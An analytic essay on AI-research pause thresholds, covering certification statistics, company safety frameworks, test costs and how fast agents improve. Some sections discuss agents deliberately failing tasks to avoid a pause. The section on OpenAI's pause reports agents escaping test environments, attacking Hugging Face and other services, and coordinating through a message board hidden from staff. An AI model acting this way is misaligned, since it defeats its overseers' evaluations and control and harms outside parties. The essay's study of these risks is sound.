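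Even a record of 270 million miles gives evidence only about the kinds of driving it includes. On 11 November 2026 California barred Waymo from freeways after several of its cars entered a stretch closed for construction and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said the cars hit nothing and nobody was hurt, so these failures would not appear in crash statistics. The company stopped driverless freeway rides nationwide but continued on city streets. Millions of safe miles in cities had given little evidence of how the cars would behave at a freeway closure, just as success on retail tasks gave little evidence of an agent's ability to handle car insurance.

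Waymo's record also combines many versions of the software, while Kalra and Paddock's calculation treats all the miles as trials of one driver. If no update ever made the cars more dangerous, the average over the whole record would overstate the current risk and the bound would still be safe to use, but nobody can assume that every update was harmless. Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) reports that one of the two recalls still had no fix at the end of November, and any fix will change the system again.

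Suppose instead that only the miles driven by the newest version count, and that it has driven 50 million miles without a death. The upper bound on its death rate is then 6 per 100 million miles, more than five times the human rate. Injuries give an earlier but not immediate warning. At the rate of 37 injuries in 270 million miles, a new version would have one or two in its first 10 million miles. A version twice as dangerous would have about three, and the difference would be too small to notice.

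Agents change more abruptly than cars. OpenAI's researchers used a succession of models between March and October 2026, so even a perfect record over those months would not have certified the last one. The old record is only prior evidence about a new model, and a developer who doesn't use it needs 59 new successes on long tasks to certify a 95 percent success rate again.

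## What a pause threshold must prove, and who bears the burden of proof

A new model needs 59 fresh successes only if a rule requires its success rate to be certified. The leading companies, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have each published thresholds for how much AI research a model would have to do before the company treats it as a much greater danger. None of these thresholds requires certification or specifies a task length, success rate, confidence level or number of trials.

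### What the companies' thresholds require

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December. There are two ways to meet its threshold for automated research. One is for Anthropic's models to be able to replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The other is for Anthropic to "observe or expect" AI progress at twice the baseline rate. The baseline is either the pace Anthropic would expect without much help from AI or the fastest pace it sustained without such help over at least three model generations, whichever is higher. The second route also requires that automation plausibly accounts for much of the doubling and that progress is likely to accelerate further.

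Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has two levels for AI research. A model reaches the acceleration level if Google has used it to speed up AI development and progress is "substantially accelerating from historical rates". It reaches the automation level if it can "fully automate the work of any team of researchers at Google" that improves AI capabilities, at about the same cost.

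OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has a High and a Critical level for each kind of risk. In the 2025 version, self-improvement becomes Critical when OpenAI has a superhuman research-scientist agent, or when AI has for several months let it produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said this framework was still the foundation of its approach. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that OpenAI gives no criterion for telling a superhuman research scientist from a model that is superhuman at narrower tasks.

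| Company | Numbers in the threshold | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Cost within a factor of five, or double the pace of progress | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy |
| Google | None | Internal governance bodies |
| OpenAI | A generation of progress in a fifth of the 2024 time | Company leaders, with advice from an internal Safety Advisory Group |

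Crossing one of these thresholds doesn't necessarily stop development either. Google requires safeguards against misuse and misbehaviour before it releases such a model or uses it internally in high-risk ways, but not before it develops the model further. OpenAI requires safeguards during development once a model reaches the Critical level. Anthropic promises to delay development if it has a clear lead over its competitors and cannot yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It also promises a delay if all its competitors at that level have stronger safety measures. It makes no other firm commitment to stop, though it says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic would slow down or pause only if rivals verifiably did the same.

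California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish the thresholds they use, but it lets them choose the wording and doesn't set a success rate at which they must pause.

### Who has to prove what

The companies' documents differ in what happens when the evidence is unclear. From October 2024, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* required an affirmative case that a model was far enough below each threshold. Under the 2025 version, the company could deploy a model without stronger safeguards only if its capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. Under the current version, a model crosses the research threshold when Anthropic determines that it has. Uncertainty can therefore now result in no change, whereas it previously counted in favour of stronger safeguards.

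Google uses the older kind of wording for a lower level of risk, which applies when a model is so aware of its situation and so good at evading oversight that "we cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". In 2026 OpenAI took the same approach to cyberattacks when it announced that it "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities" in its next model. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) had described preliminary evidence that a model called Astra might meet the Critical threshold, and said this made work on safeguards during training more urgent.

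A month earlier, after one of OpenAI's models broke out of a test and attacked another company, people had disagreed about how much proof the same threshold needed. Fortune (2026) reported the view that a model might have to demonstrate a more severe attack, such as gaining deep control of an operating system, before the threshold applied. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network replied that if this incident did not count as Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked.

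A pause rule with a stated success rate would need to specify in advance who bears the burden of proof. Suppose the rate is 95 percent on long tasks. Under a *certify rule*, development pauses once testers have certified that an agent succeeds at least 95 percent of the time. Under a *rule-out rule*, development pauses unless testers have ruled out a success rate that high.

Suppose an agent passes 29 of 31 independent, fairly chosen long tasks. The lower confidence bound on its success rate is about 81 percent and the upper bound is about 99 percent. The test has neither certified nor ruled out a 95 percent success rate, so development continues under the certify rule but pauses under the rule-out rule.

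The two rules would agree if the standard were 80 or 99 percent instead. Both would pause at 80, because the lower bound of 81 percent is enough to certify it. Neither would pause at 99, which is above the upper bound of 98.8 percent (before rounding). The burden of proof matters only when the standard lies between the two bounds, which are 18 percentage points apart with 31 tasks.

With only 31 tasks, a certify rule set at a 95 percent success rate could never pause development, because even 31 straight passes certify only about 91 percent. The rule-out rule would pause development unless the agent failed at least five tasks, enough to rule out 95 percent. With 124 tasks, two or fewer failures certify 95 percent, and 11 or more rule it out. The next table gives the chance that each rule pauses development at each test size.

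| Agent's true success rate | Certify rule, 31 tasks | Rule-out rule, 31 tasks | Certify rule, 124 tasks | Rule-out rule, 124 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 percent | 0 | 23% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 90 percent | 0 | 81% | under 0.1% | 29% |
| 95 percent | 0 | 98% | 5% | 95% |
| 98 percent | 0 | over 99.9% | 55% | over 99.9% |
| 99 percent | 0 | over 99.9% | 87% | over 99.9% |

### What each rule costs when it is wrong

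The certify rule can miss a pause that was needed, and the rule-out rule can impose one that wasn't. Let *M* be the cost of a missed pause, *N* the cost of a needless one, and π the probability that the agent really meets the 95 percent standard. Continuing then has an expected cost of π*M*, and pausing has an expected cost of (1 − π)*N*. Pausing is cheaper when

*M*/*N* > (1 − π)/π.

The value of π depends on what the testers believed beforehand. If they started with a flat prior, then after 29 passes in 31 there is a 21 percent chance that the agent's success rate is above 95 percent. Pausing then has the lower expected harm if a missed pause would do more than 3.7 times as much harm as a needless one. If it would do ten times as much, for example, the expected harm is 2.1*N* from continuing and 0.8*N* from pausing, where *N* is the harm from a needless pause.

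But a flat prior gives the agent only a 5 percent chance of having a success rate above 95 percent before the test. Testers who gave it an even chance, and treated all rates on each side of 95 percent as equally likely, would put the probability at 84 percent after the same result. They should pause even if a missed pause is only a fifth as harmful as a needless one. People who agree on how harmful each error is can therefore still disagree about whether to pause, because they start from different priors.

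By the same formula, someone who will pause only when 95 percent sure that the agent meets the standard treats a needless pause as 19 times as bad as a missed one. The ratio is reversed for someone who will continue only when 95 percent sure that the agent doesn't meet it. A confidence bound is not a probability of this kind, but rules based on confidence bounds lean in the same directions. Few people who propose a pause would consider a needless one 19 times as bad as a missed one, so a certify rule at 95 percent confidence fits badly with the usual reasons for having a pause.

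A longer test reduces errors under both rules. Suppose an agent is equally likely to have a true rate of 90 or 99 percent. With 31 tasks, the certify rule misses every needed pause, while the rule-out rule needlessly pauses 81 percent of the weaker agents. The rule-out rule does less expected harm unless a needless pause is at least 1.2 times as bad as a missed one. With 124 tasks, the certify rule misses 13 percent of the needed pauses, and the rule-out rule needlessly pauses 29 percent of the weaker agents. At that length, the certify rule does less expected harm unless a missed pause is more than 2.3 times as bad as a needless one.

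Anthropic's policy contains the best argument that a needless pause is harmful. If one developer stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the one that stopped can no longer do safety research at the frontier. This argument applies to a pause by one company, and is much weaker against a pause that binds all of them. The case for a high *M* is that a needless pause can end after more testing, but nobody can undo the effects of an agent that has already sped up the development of its successors.

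### How reliable is reliable enough?

The best argument for a standard of 95 or 99 percent is that an agent below it still needs people. Thomas Kwa, writing for METR, pointed out that halving how often a person must step in doesn't halve the person's work. As agents take on longer tasks, they probably fail in more complicated ways, and each failure takes longer to fix. If a project requires 50 long tasks to all succeed, an agent at 95 percent completes it 8 percent of the time, and an agent at 99 percent 61 percent of the time. A pause at 80 percent would halt development because of agents that would almost never finish such a project alone.

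But a much less reliable agent can do the same work if someone can check the results and run it again. If the attempts are independent and the check is perfect, an agent that succeeds half the time has a 97 percent chance of at least one success in five attempts, and an agent that succeeds 80 percent of the time has a 96 percent chance in two. Anthropic's threshold allows for this, perhaps unintentionally, because if one attempt costs as much as a person doing the task, five attempts still fall within its fivefold limit on cost.

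Real attempts are not independent, which weakens the argument. GPT-5 failed some METR tasks on every run, and more repeats would not have helped with those. Many research results are also hard to check.

The stronger evidence for a lower standard is Anthropic's recent progress. METR estimated that the company's models improved about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as they had before. According to Tom's Hardware, Claude succeeded at 76 percent of Anthropic's hardest and least specified coding tasks in May, up 50 percentage points in six months. Factors other than AI probably influenced the early acceleration, and the coding tasks are not a random sample of research. Even so, AI seems to have sped up research considerably before it was 95 percent reliable on the hardest work. If a pause is meant to prevent that acceleration, a 95 percent standard on long tasks is probably too high.

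Another approach is to act at a lower standard that testers can measure, while keeping the high standard as the real concern. Passing 29 of 31 tasks certifies an 80 percent success rate, while certifying 95 percent with two failures takes 124 tasks. Anthropic's policy suggests it may be sensible to add earlier or "easier-to-measure" thresholds that trigger less demanding safeguards. Google already sets "alert thresholds" slightly below its main ones, in case a model reaches the main threshold before the next full assessment.

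Choosing how far below to set the lower standard is difficult. An agent at 80 percent might reach 95 percent with the next model or stay near 80 for years, and a test at 80 percent can't show which. Anthropic once required a sixfold safety margin, but replaced it in 2024 with a more general requirement because the science of evaluation was too immature to determine how large a margin should be. A lower threshold is easier to defend if crossing it leads to closer testing and stronger security rather than directly to a full stop.

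### Measuring the speed of research instead

If the danger is that AI speeds up AI research, testers could measure that speed directly instead of success rates. Google gives two reasons that favour this. It expects acceleration to come from systems of models built into its working methods, which a test of one agent would miss. It also doubts that anyone else will try much harder than Google to use its models for AI research, so its own progress is a fair test of what those models can do.

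In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) add that benchmarks mostly cover software engineering and give little information about how research ideas arise or which ones a company pursues. They propose recording how researchers spend their time, how a company divides its spending between people and computing, and how often AI systems subvert the work. They also propose randomised trials that compare people with AI systems. They recommend using several measures together because no single one tracks automation perfectly.

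METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most thorough attempt so far. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent 11 weeks at the company, interviewed about 15 employees, and examined data on benchmarks, computing, staff numbers and AI use. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, based on scores since October 2025 on Anthropic's version of Epoch's capabilities index.

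Anthropic's threshold is a doubling, which lies inside that interval, so the direct measurement is as inconclusive as 29 passes in 31. Development could continue if a pause required proof of a doubling, but not if continuing required proof that there had been none. The estimate also depends on the analysis as much as a fitted success curve does. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it runs from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. More trials of a single agent would not show which analysis is right.

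Anyone applying the threshold also has to decide how much of the acceleration AI caused. METR guessed that it caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration, with substantial uncertainty. The policy requires only that automation's role be plausible, but it sets a higher burden of proof for the pace itself. Since the July revision, steady or slowing progress does not meet the threshold, even if Anthropic believes progress would have been far slower without AI.

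People with access to much of the same evidence disagreed about whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that models from July had already crossed it. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's public assessment that Anthropic had passed it. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that Anthropic's private figures implied an acceleration of 1.97 times by METR's calculation, and that most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking the company had not yet crossed the threshold. That figure is 0.03 below the threshold of 2, a gap far smaller than the uncertainty in the estimate.

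In a securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had determined that it met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. It did not announce a pause and said it was evaluating the implications. Zinner points out that forecasts are useful here because benchmarks show an acceleration only after the research behind it is finished, and Anthropic has admitted that it once noticed an acceleration only after it had happened. But outsiders can't check the determination, because the filing does not identify the future models or specify how much acceleration Anthropic expects, and METR could not publish the company's forecasts.

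A threshold based on researchers' productivity would be crossed much earlier than one based on progress. Cotra estimates that if total progress doubles without faster growth in computing, improvements to algorithms must be coming about two to three times as fast. If experiments and labour contribute about equally to those improvements, the speed-up in labour is the square of that, or four to nine times. New ideas also get harder to find, so Cotra puts the current figure at around ten. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12.

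Productivity is even harder to measure than progress. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reported that each engineer was producing eight times as many lines of code, but added that this almost certainly overstates the real gain. Anthropic had reported a fourfold gain from an earlier model, and in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research considered it very unlikely that this was equivalent to everyone working four times as fast. METR (2026) found that a staff survey cited as evidence in Anthropic's February risk report revealed little about the overall level of risk, partly because the sample was too small and partly because of how Anthropic had framed the questions.

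### Agents and developers that hold back

An agent could try to avoid a pause by failing tasks on purpose, and those failures would look like evidence that it is safe. In the 124-task test, three deliberate failures are enough to prevent certification at 95 percent. The rule-out rule is harder to evade, but it can still be evaded. Suppose an agent that can succeed on 99 percent of tasks deliberately fails a tenth of them, so that its recorded success rate is about 89 percent. The certify rule would almost never pause development, and the rule-out rule would pause it only 19 percent of the time.

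Testers therefore need some evidence that a failing agent was trying to succeed. When METR tested GPT-5, it had an AI system review the model's reasoning. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says this helped establish that the model was unlikely to be strategically underperforming. OpenAI's answers to a checklist of questions about the model also made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading. METR expected extending this approach to more capable models to take considerable work. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as limitations that models may have stronger covert capabilities, and may recognise tests more often, than the company believes.

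A rule-out rule could account for this by counting only failures that testers can explain, for example by pointing to the mistake in the agent's work and seeing that the agent tried to avoid it. A failure nobody could explain would count as a pass. In the 124-task test, testers would then need 11 explained failures to rule out a 95 percent success rate.

A certify rule gives developers a reason to test less, because a company that runs no tests, or stops after 58 tasks, can never trigger a pause. Under the rule-out rule, a company with no test results has to pause because it has ruled out nothing. This gives developers a reason to test more, but they could still lower the agent's score by giving it poor tools or leaving faulty tasks in the benchmark. If a tenth of the tasks were broken, a perfect agent would score about 90 percent, and with 124 tasks the company would avoid a pause 71 percent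 of the time.

Whichever rule applies, someone other than the developer should choose the tasks, set up the agent and examine the failures. This is not yet normal practice for AI research. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* notes that GPT-5.5's documentation listed outside evaluators for every tracked category except self-improvement, and argues that independent bodies should decide when a model crosses the threshold. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* similarly criticises Google's reliance on internal judgement. Anthropic's written policy goes further than either company's. Once its models cross the research threshold, outside reviewers with no financial interest in the company must review any risk report with significant redactions. But the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer still make the decision, and the reviewers comment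 on it after seeing the company's evidence.

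## How long certification takes compared with how fast agents improve

Testers who have a suitable set of long tasks could probably certify an agent in a few weeks. At the pace of late 2026, agents' time horizons grow by about 9 percent in two weeks, too little to matter much. Testers without such a set have to build one first, and METR released each of the two large extensions of its task suite about ten months after the previous version. At that pace of growth, time horizons increase about sevenfold in ten months.

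Certifying a 95 percent success rate takes at least 59 tasks. The table gives rough times for each stage of a test with 59 tasks of 40 hours each.

| Stage | Rough time |
|---|---|
| Designing the tasks | Nearly three years at METR's pace in 2025 |
| Timing people on them | Four weeks with 59 people working full time |
| Running the agent | Hours to weeks, depending on the task |
| Checking for broken tasks and cheating | One to two weeks |
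| Publishing the result | Up to about two months |

### From a finished agent to a published result

METR usually tests a model with about 1,000 runs, six per task. In theory the runs take about a day, but METR often has to restart some because its software breaks or a task needs fixing. Staff then look for cheating and check that the agent had a large enough token budget. The whole process takes at least one to two weeks.

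A certification test needs only one run of each task, but the runs are longer and reviewers have to examine every pass. If each pass takes one reviewer a day to check, six reviewers would need about two weeks to check 59 passes.

On very large tasks, the runs themselves can take longer than that. In MirrorCode, a benchmark that Epoch AI developed with METR, an agent has to rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code. *MirrorCode* describes one run that lasted 19 days and cost $2,600. Most runs don't need that long. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch believes the same work would take a human engineer two to 17 weeks.

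Testers can set a time limit, but the limit affects the success rate. Epoch AI allows seven days per attempt on its public leaderboard, so an agent that needed 19 days would fail. The success rate also depends on the passing score. The best AI-built versions of gotree passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, but the leaderboard counts only a perfect score as success. Anyone writing a pause rule would have to decide whether one obscure error in a project of several weeks makes it a failure.

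Publication can add more delay. METR added GPT-5.2 to its chart on 4 February 2026, about two months after OpenAI released the model. As of May, METR had published no time horizon for Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5. It says its capacity is limited and it may skip some releases. A pause rule could not rely on such voluntary testing, because the model that crosses the threshold might be one that nobody has tested.

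### What 59 or 299 week-long tasks would cost

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR pays the people it times at least $50 an hour, so one attempt at a 40-hour task costs at least $2,000. METR typically has about four people attempt each task, which brings the total to $8,000.

The full cost is probably several times higher. A METR employee has estimated that timing two people on each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours, for a total of 3,200 hours, could easily cost more than a million dollars, or over $300 an hour. The next table uses both rates.

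| Tasks of 40 hours | People timed per task | Hours of work | Cost at $50 an hour | Cost at $300 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 1 | 2,360 | $118,000 | $0.7 million |
| 59 | 4 | 9,440 | $472,000 | $2.8 million |
| 299 | 1 | 11,960 | $598,000 | $3.6 million |
| 299 | 4 | 47,840 | $2.4 million | $14.4 million |

These figures leave out the cost of designing the tasks. Running the agent adds little. Even at $2,600 a run, running each task once would cost about $153,000 for 59 tasks and $777,000 for 299.

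A large AI developer could easily afford to time four people on each of 299 week-long tasks. This would cost about as much as OpenAI's investigation of its models' attack on the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that experts estimated OpenAI had spent between $4 million and $15 million on computing for that investigation.

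Recruiting enough people would be harder than paying them. To time four people on each of 59 tasks within four weeks, METR would need 59 skilled professionals working full time, and 299 tasks would require 299. Lee doubts that many experienced programmers would take on tasks lasting several weeks, since they might have to leave their jobs.

Testers can avoid most of this work by estimating how long a task would take, as METR did for most of its November 2026 suite. Estimates are less precise, but that may be acceptable for a rule about tasks of eight hours or more, since a task estimated at 40 hours would still qualify if it really took ten.

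### Why new tasks arrive too slowly

METR's suite had 14 tasks of eight hours or more in March 2025 and 31 in January 2026, an increase of 1.7 a month. At this rate, building 59 long tasks would take almost three years and building 299 would take nearly 15. METR was also doing other work, so a well-funded group with no other duties could go faster. But the human completion times in METR's two main collections took several researcher-years to gather and are still incomplete.

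The number of long tasks slightly more than doubled while the leading 50 percent time horizon rose about fivefold, from one hour to nearly five. The enlarged suite came out at the end of January 2026, and METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for the three months to February already described it as nearly saturated.

On 8 May, METR gave notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Kinniment and colleagues published results from longer tasks six and a half months later. Throughout that time, readers of METR's public chart could not reliably distinguish an agent with a time horizon of 20 hours from one with a horizon of 60 hours.

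The same problem affected the MirrorCode benchmark before it was finished. In April, *MirrorCode* (Rein, 2026) reported evidence that AI could already do some of the benchmark's weeks-long tasks. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) presented the complete benchmark in late June.

MirrorCode also shows how testers can build large tasks faster. The original program serves as the answer key, so nobody has to write a solution or judge the result by eye. Epoch estimated how long the tasks would take humans instead of measuring it. Epoch also made most forms of cheating useless, for example by hiding about a third of the tests and scoring the code on a separate system without the original program. When Epoch told agents to cheat, none succeeded on the current version. This extra design work should reduce the time reviewers spend on each new agent.

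But the benchmark covers only one kind of work. An agent copying a program can check its output against the original at any time, which a researcher with a new idea cannot do. Most of the programs are also public, so an agent may have seen the code in training. The sample is also small, with 15 programs on the leaderboard, each rebuilt in two programming languages. If success in one language always meant success in the other, a perfect score would certify a success rate of only 82 percent.

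AI could in principle speed up building tasks too, but Newsroom America reported on AI-designed evaluations that were useless, which suggests that AI cannot yet do the hardest part.

### How far agents move during a test

Faisal reports that time horizons are now doubling about every 3.6 months, so after *m* months they have grown by a factor of 2^(*m*/3.6). Suppose that the newest agents succeed on exactly 95 percent of tasks of some fixed length when testing begins. The last two columns of the table give the success rate on tasks of that length for the agents that are newest when the delay ends, first on METR's curve with the slope of Claude Opus 4.6 and then under the constant failure rate model.

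| Delay | Growth in time horizons | Success rate, METR's curve | Success rate, constant failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 9 percent | 95.2 percent | 95.4 percent |
| 2 months | 47 percent | 96.0 percent | 96.6 percent |
| 6 months | 3.2 times | 97.4 percent | 98.4 percent |
| 12 months | 10 times | 98.7 percent | 99.5 percent |

The one or two weeks that METR spends running and checking a test matter little, because the success rate changes by less than half a percentage point in that time, far less than the uncertainty in a test of 59 tasks. A delay of six months or a year is much more serious, because the failure rate could fall by half in six months and by nine tenths in a year.

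Agents improve in jumps. Cotra points out that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 only two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and METR's estimate of the 50 percent time horizon rose from under five hours to 12. That is growth of 150 percent, while steady doubling every 3.6 months would have produced 60 percent. A jump of this size would raise an agent's success rate from 80 percent to between 87 and 91 percent in one release. Part of the jump may be noise, however. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved the estimate for Opus 4.6 to about eight or 20 hours.

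Forecasters have tended to expect slower growth than has occurred. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the leading 50 percent time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with a one in five chance that it would exceed about 40 hours. In April, Lee calculated that agents would manage week-long tasks in 2027 if horizons kept doubling every six or seven months, as they had in earlier years. Agents were managing week-long tasks by November 2026.

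The faster pace may apply only to some kinds of work. Epoch AI found that AI progress had accelerated on three measures, but these mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Agents may be improving more slowly at research that depends on judgement. Testers would then have more time to certify each agent, but tests of judgement also take longer to build and grade.

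### How much warning a lower threshold gives

If testers cannot certify success rates of 95 or 99 percent quickly, they could start preparing when agents reach 80 percent. The time this gives them depends on how much the 50 percent time horizon has to grow before agents reach the higher rate on tasks of the same length.

Under the constant failure rate model, raising an agent's success rate on a task from 80 to 99 percent requires its 50 percent time horizon to grow by a factor of ln(0.8)/ln(0.99) = 22.2. The factor doesn't depend on task length, so it is the same for eight-hour and 40-hour tasks. This growth takes log₂(22.2) = 4.5 doublings, or 16 months at 3.6 months per doubling.

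On METR's curve, raising the success rate from 80 percent to 99 percent means raising the odds of success from 4:1 to 99:1, a factor of 24.75. With the slope for Opus 4.6, the 50 percent time horizon has to grow by a factor of 24.75^1.68, or about 220. That is 7.8 doublings, which would take 28 months.

| Success curve | From 80 to 95 percent | From 80 to 99 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 8 months | 16 months |
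| METR's curve, one slope for all agents | 10 months | 20 months |
| METR's curve, slope for Opus 4.6 | 14 months | 28 months |

The middle row deserves the most weight because it uses the curve with a shared slope, which did best in the comparison by METR (2026). However, that result is weak evidence about success rates near 99 percent.

In November 2026, estimates of the leading 80 percent time horizon on benchmark tasks were about four and nine hours. If the higher estimate is right, agents have already reached 80 percent on eight-hour tasks. If the lower one is right, they will get there one doubling later, in March 2027. For a starting date between November 2026 and March 2027, the table implies that agents will reach 95 percent between July 2027 and spring 2028, and 99 percent between spring 2028 and summer 2029. These dates apply to tasks that a computer can grade. Agents in use at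 OpenAI were much further from 80 percent on eight-hour tasks.

All of these figures assume steady doubling and a constant slope. The doubling time is the better supported of the two. ErnestScribbler found less than 10 percent variation in it, which would change a 16-month warning by less than two months. One untested possibility is that METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people. If so, the listed times for those tasks are too short, and time horizons have been growing faster than the chart indicates.

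Time horizons may also grow less steadily at longer task lengths. If difficulty for AI levels off above 30 hours, as Nguyen and Fithian found it does between two and 30 minutes, time horizons could rise quickly while success on eight-hour tasks hardly changed. Testers who tracked only the 50 percent time horizon would then expect 99 percent reliability too soon. If difficulty instead rose steeply over some range of longer tasks, they would expect it too late.

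The warning would be shorter if agents' progress accelerated. If the doubling time fell to 1.8 months, every figure in the table would halve. Gradual acceleration would shorten the longest warnings most. If the next doubling took 3.6 months and each later one took 10 percent less time than the one before, the 16-month warning would fall to about 13 months and the 28-month warning to 20.

Nobody knows how likely this is. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR thought AI probably drove much of Anthropic's 1.9-fold speed-up but cited no decisive evidence. If AI is the cause, better agents should bring further acceleration. The 3.6-month doubling time may already include some of this speed-up, so dividing the warning times by 1.9 could count that part twice.

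The table measures warning from the moment agents truly reach 80 percent, but a test takes longer to confirm it. With 37 tasks and three failures allowed, an agent needs a true success rate of about 90 percent to have an even chance of being certified at 80 percent. Agents go from 80 to 90 percent in four months under the constant failure rate model and seven months on METR's curve for Opus 4.6. That leaves about four months of warning before 95 percent under the first model and six and a half under the second. If testers start building tasks for the harder test only then, and need as long as METR did after its notice in May, agents will reach 95 percent before the tasks are ready or at about the same time. Requiring developers to show that their agents' success rates are below 80 percent would give earlier warning but cause more false alarms.

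### Ways to shorten the delay

The most useful step would be to build the tasks before anyone needs them. This is easier for a pause rule with a fixed task length than for METR's work on time horizons. METR needs ever longer tasks to find the length at which agents start to fail, but a set of eight-hour tasks can test for 95 percent reliability however capable agents become. To have 59 tasks ready in six months, testers would need to build about ten a month, nearly six times METR's earlier pace.

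Testers would also have to keep the tasks secret. Epoch has published 22 of MirrorCode's 25 programs and kept three private. For its private tasks, METR uses only computing providers that retain no data, and finding one can delay tests of models with downloadable weights. Each test still exposes the tasks to some extent, especially when the developer runs the agent on its own computers. Testers could limit this exposure by drawing 59 tasks at random from a larger stock and retiring them after use, but they would need 59 new tasks for each further test. Old tasks may also stop representing research as it changes.

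Testing models before release removes the wait for a public version. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes its pre-release evaluation of GPT-5, and METR added the model's time horizon to its chart in the month of release. But a developer can use a model for its own research long before releasing it, so the relevant date for a rule about automated research is when the developer's staff first get access. Testing that early requires the developer's cooperation, and METR has to set up access controls and deal with unfamiliar software for each unreleased model.

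Developers could also test checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. Monthly tests would catch most changes in time, since horizons grow by about 21 percent a month. However, an unfinished model may do badly on long tasks because it has not yet learned to use its tools, so a low score could be falsely reassuring. Good results on long tasks may appear only late in training, when there is little time left to act.

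Frequent testing also raises the chance of a false certificate. If testers gave ten agents with a true success rate of exactly 95 percent a fresh 59-task test each, there would be a 39 percent chance that at least one passed. To keep that chance near 5 percent, each agent would need to pass 104 tasks in a row. Under a pause rule, a false certificate only means stopping slightly too early, so some people might accept the higher error rate to run fewer tasks.

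### What set off OpenAI's pause

OpenAI paused some training in the summer of 2026 without certifying anything. In July its models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face and four other services. OpenAI immediately stopped using its frontier models in research systems for any run that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It resumed some of this work fairly quickly under tighter controls.

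OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from rewards for successful attempts. When OpenAI announced the pause on 18 August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Forlini reports that this was the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its development over safety concerns.

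A capability threshold was also a factor. Constantin's *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (2026) reported on 7 August that OpenAI was pausing some work on its unreleased model Astra because it could not rule out critical cyberattack abilities. ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) adds that internal assessments had found significant advances in coding and cybersecurity in the preceding days. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face attack specifically.

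Even so, the first halt came straight after the attack, before OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra. That conclusion rested on preliminary evidence about cyberattacks, with no measured success rate on long tasks. The pause was therefore mainly a response to the attack, though it also mattered that OpenAI could not show Astra was below the threshold.

OpenAI's new monitoring system allows a decision on whether to pause a run in about an hour, much faster than any certification test. The system aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. Staff are expected to pause the run if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false.

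Such a system can only respond to what it detects. Forlini reports that OpenAI's agents had worked together for months before the July attack, leaving one another notes on a message board that staff did not know about. In September, despite the improvements made after the first attack, the agents escaped from a secure test environment a second time, and the company paused training again (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*).

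Incidents also give poor warning of the change that a reliability threshold is meant to catch. When an agent breaks into another company, the victim can report it, but a rise in an agent's success rate on long research tasks from 80 to 95 percent causes no incident and gives the company that owns it good reason to assign it more work.
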